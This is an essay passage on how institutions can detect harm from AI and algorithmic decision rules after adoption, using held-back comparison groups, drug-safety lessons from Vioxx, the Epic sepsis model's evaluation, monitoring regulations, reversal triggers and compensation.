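Regulators still learn of most problems from doctors, patients and companies who report suspected side effects. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (Norén, Donegan and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of more than 2,400 safety signals from 1986 to 2019, only 2.9% of which rested on systematic analysis of patient data. About two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on voluntary reports, according to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*.

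These reports work even though most side effects are never reported to the regulator. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a review that put under-reporting as high as 94%, and a Canadian study in which doctors reported only 4% of 674 cases of a life-threatening skin reaction. A few reports can still be enough to reveal a harm as unusual as thalidomide's.

Reports of suspected side effects are a poor way to detect harm when the harm is a common illness. In 2004 a senior FDA official explained that the agency had watched reports about Vioxx closely but could hardly attribute heart attacks to the drug when so many Americans have them anyway (California Healthline's *Merck Withdraws Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*).

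Moslemzadeh and colleagues tested whether a search of records would have done better. They took British general practice records on 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. They compared each patient's use of the drug in the three months before the event with use in earlier three-month periods. This method would have revealed a raised risk two years after the drug's launch, more than three years before its withdrawal. A second method, which compared these patients with similar users who had no such event, would have taken three years.

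The search was easier because the researchers knew which drug and which harm to look for. Their first method can also exaggerate the risk of a new drug. While sales are growing, people are more likely to be taking the drug in later months than in earlier ones, whether or not it harms them. That may be why the first method gave an 83% increase in risk over the whole period and the second gave 18%. But even a doubtful signal in 2001 would have been a reason to start a placebo trial sooner.

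Searching for everything at once produces many false alarms. In one European pilot that Norén and colleagues describe, reviewers examined about 500 statistical signals from British records, quickly dismissed more than 400, and found no new side effect. The two methods work best in sequence. The FDA first learned from a published report that an infant on a beta-blocker had developed dangerously low blood sugar. It then used Sentinel to measure how many children took beta-blockers and how often they developed this problem, and added a warning for the whole class of drugs.

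Few AI proposals have either source of information. A family whose relative dies after an ambulance comes late doesn't know which dispatch rule was in use, and no national office collects reports about ordinances. A complaints line would catch obvious failures, such as a call that nobody answered. To find a small rise in ordinary deaths, the service would have to search its own records and have something to compare them with.

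### The held-back group

Once the new dispatch rule applies to every call, the service can compare deaths only with those of earlier years. An extra 200 deaths a year would stand out from chance variation of about 63, but a bad influenza season or an aging population could add as many.

A held-back group is a part of the population kept on the old practice so that the comparison survives. Suppose the service chooses a tenth of its calls by lot and handles them under the old rule. The difficulty is size. With 180,000 calls a year under the new rule, 20,000 under the old one and a death rate near 2%, the standard error of the difference (its typical error from chance) is

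√[0.02 × 0.98 × (1/180,000 + 1/20,000)] ≈ 0.0010

or about 0.10 percentage points after one year. The harmful version of the rule raises the death rate by 0.1 points, so in a typical year the harm would be no larger than the noise. For 80% power at a two-sided 5% level, the difference has to be 2.8 times its standard error. The table shows how long that takes if calls are independent.

| Rise in the death rate | Extra deaths a year | Time to detect it | Extra deaths by then |
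|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 180 | 8.6 years | 1,550 |
| 0.2 points | 360 | 2.2 years | 780 |
| 0.5 points | 900 | 4 months | 320 |
| 1 point | 1,800 | 5 weeks | 160 |

Smaller harms cause more deaths before anyone detects them. Halving the harm halves the deaths each year but roughly quadruples the time needed to detect it, so total deaths roughly double. A larger held-back group shortens this time only up to a point. With the calls split evenly, detecting a rise of 0.1 points would still take about three years.

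The service can detect harm sooner if it knows where the harm would fall. Suppose half of all deaths occur among the 10,000 most urgent calls, and a bad rule would do all its damage there. The death rate in that group would rise from 20% to 22%, and the service could detect the rise in about three and a half years using the same held-back tenth. So reviewers should write down how a proposal might do harm, and the service should concentrate its surveillance on those cases.

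Holding calls back can also lead to avoidable deaths. If the new rule would save 400 lives a year, keeping a tenth of calls on the old one loses 40 of them. That is a large loss for a slow answer about a rule that has already done well in a large trial, so the service might keep a held-back group for a year or two and then form a new one whenever something important changes.

The case for a permanent group is strongest when a risk score must be updated from the results of its own use. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) discusses a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Doctors give aspirin to women with high scores. Suppose women with a certain scan result have a 20% risk without aspirin and an 8% risk with it. The score flags them, they take aspirin, and the records show a risk of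 8%. A new score trained on those records would rate them as fairly safe, doctors would stop the aspirin, and the risk would return to 20%.

The remedy is to calculate no score for a randomly chosen group, treat them as doctors would have done without it, and train the next version on their results. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, the total harm from this method grows no faster than *N* to the power of two thirds, where *N* is the population size. At that rate, a population eight times as large suffers four times the harm, or half as much per person. With any method that leaves a lasting error in the score, the harm grows in proportion to *N*. They argue that scoring everyone can therefore be the less ethical choice, because everyone then gets an inaccurate score. The argument is good for a large health system but weaker for a single clinic, which would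 have to leave a much larger share of its patients without a score.

### When surveillance justifies a lower bar

Monitoring lowers the adoption threshold only by shortening the time a bad rule stays in force. The threshold for the dispatch rule fell to 11% if the service could find and remove a harmful rule within three months. The table shows that it couldn't do this for a rule that caused a rise of 0.1 points. If the service could detect the harm only through the held-back tenth, the loss from a false adoption would be about 1,550 lives, and the threshold would be about 80%.

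But monitoring quickly reveals some of the ways a rule can fail. If the software crashed or sent ambulances to the wrong district, dispatchers would know within the hour. The service can therefore accept less advance evidence about crashes, provided it can switch back at once, while still requiring a trial to rule out a small rise in deaths. The water utility can also rely on monitoring for most of its valves, because residents report a burst pipe immediately.

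So a promise to monitor justifies a lower bar only for harms that are large compared with ordinary variation, appear soon, can be traced to the change, and end when the change is reversed. A data center doesn't meet the last condition, because measuring its noise after construction doesn't reduce it. The welfare rule that stops payments only partly meets the third, unless the agency phones a sample of the people it has cut off to find those who don't know how to appeal.

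### Models, conditions and staff change

A trial becomes weaker evidence about a system when the supplier updates the model or the patients change. A service can treat each new version as a fresh proposal, run it silently beside the old one, and hold back some calls if the two often disagree.

The way staff use a system also changes. When people can accept or reject its advice, the institution has adopted the combination of staff and software, as Zhao notes. Suppose dispatchers overruled 30% of the recommendations during the trial and overrule 3% two years later. They may have learned that the system is usually right, or they may have stopped checking. The death rate could rise even though the software is identical. Staff can also make the opposite mistake, ignoring every alarm because the system raises so many.

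Zhao therefore wants institutions to monitor results, overrides and the mix of actions taken, both overall and for separate groups, and to review or withdraw a system after any material change. The ambulance service could also test its dispatchers' attention in training by showing them a plainly wrong recommendation. Airports test screeners in a similar way by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans.

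The Epic sepsis model shows how long an institution can rely on a supplier's figures. Hundreds of hospitals used the model, a program from the largest American maker of hospital record software that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis. Epic had reported accuracy scores of 0.76 to 0.83. The score is the probability that the model rates a random patient with sepsis as higher risk than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

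In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the sepsis prediction model in JAMA Internal Medicine. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model had an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed two thirds of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. In a separate study of 24 hospitals, Wong and colleagues found that when the patient population changed in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, the same model's daily alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

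Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to adjust the model before using it, and in 2022 it released a revised version and recommended training it on each hospital's own data. The alerts may still have been useful despite the model's poor score. In a randomized trial at a Cleveland emergency department, patients received antibiotics sooner when staff could see the alerts. But hospitals had relied on the model for years before outsiders published a large test of it, and any hospital could have compared the alerts with its own records.

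### Duties to monitor AI

Regulators have begun to ask for such checks, mostly for medical software. In December 2024 the FDA issued guidance on change plans. In these plans, the maker of an AI device describes future updates and how it will test them, and it can then release those updates without a new application. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues worry that letting developers update freely could hide the kind of error that skewed the pre-eclampsia score. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance encouraging makers to plan how they will monitor performance after sale, and that September it asked the public how to measure performance in everyday use.

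British rules in force since June 2025 require makers of medical devices, including software, to collect data on their products in use and report serious incidents within 15 days. In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits most hospitals, issued voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance recommends that hospitals monitor their AI tools and share reports of problems confidentially.

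The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk, including software that dispatches ambulances. Developers will have to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its life. They must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. Organizations that use a system must monitor it and stop using it if they have reason to think it is dangerous. The postponement of the high-risk rules should delay these duties too.

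None of these measures requires keeping a comparison group on the old practice. A hospital could therefore comply with all of them and know how often its software was right, but not know whether patients were doing better than they would have without it.

### Reversing a mistake

A permanent rule needs a trigger for reversal written in advance, just as a provisional one needs a stopping rule. Patients went on taking Vioxx while experts debated Merck's explanation about naproxen. With a trigger in place, the drug's defenders would have had to prove that explanation before patients could keep taking it.

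A trigger has to allow for some chance variation. If the ambulance service checked 20 measures every month and reacted whenever one passed the 2.5% level, it would have about six false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore them. If it instead restored the old rule whenever the death rate in any quarter was half a percentage point higher than in the held-back group, it would have a false alarm about once in 30 years. This trigger would catch a one-point rise within the quarter 99% of the time but would very rarely catch a 0.1-point rise, so the service would also need to review the accumulated results each year.

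Someone must have the power to act on the trigger. The AI Now Institute, an AI policy research group, observes that the FDA's influence over a company is greatest before approval and drops sharply once the product is on sale. A council similarly loses influence over a supplier once it signs a long software contract, so before signing it should secure the right to stop using the system. In the ambulance service, any duty supervisor could have the authority to restore the old rule for a day, and the medical director could restore it for longer. Restarting the new rule should require approval from more people than stopping it.

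Staff also need a way to bypass a manager who doesn't see a problem they have found. After the dispute over Graham's work on Vioxx, the FDA announced a panel of staff and outside experts, none of them involved in the original decision, who would have 30 days to advise on such disagreements. The service could set up a similar panel for a dispatcher who believes the rule is causing deaths.

Reversing a change also requires that the old practice still work. A held-back group keeps staff used to it, as the weekly lottery would during a trial. Without such a group, the service should keep the old software and instructions, avoid selling any station that the old rule needs, and practice switching back once a year. A council should write into a new ordinance that the previous text returns if the new one lapses, since simple repeal could leave the town with no rule.

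Restoring the old practice does nothing for people the new one has already harmed. Merck faced lawsuits from 47,000 people over Vioxx and agreed to pay $4.85 billion, an average of about $103,000 each if all had shared in it. Those claimants could point to a trial in which the drug roughly doubled the risk. But if a bad dispatch rule raises the death rate from 2.0% to 2.1%, it causes about one in 21 of the deaths under it, and nobody can tell which ones. A court would reject every claim if it required each family to show that the rule probably caused the death. A fund could instead pay every bereaved family one twenty-first of a full award, which would cost the same in total as fully compensating only the families of people the rule killed.

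Compensating victims is easier when records identify them. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme used automated averaging of tax data to accuse welfare recipients of owing money. The scheme continued for years despite early complaints. In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts, and later settlements added compensation for distress.

Because submitting a proposal is nearly free, the supplier of an AI system has little reason to withhold proposals it doubts unless it must pay part of any compensation. Liability can also discourage an institution from looking for harm, because it must pay for the harm it finds. The institution can reduce that danger by setting the money aside at adoption and paying without requiring anyone to admit fault, so that an official can reverse a rule without confessing to a mistake.
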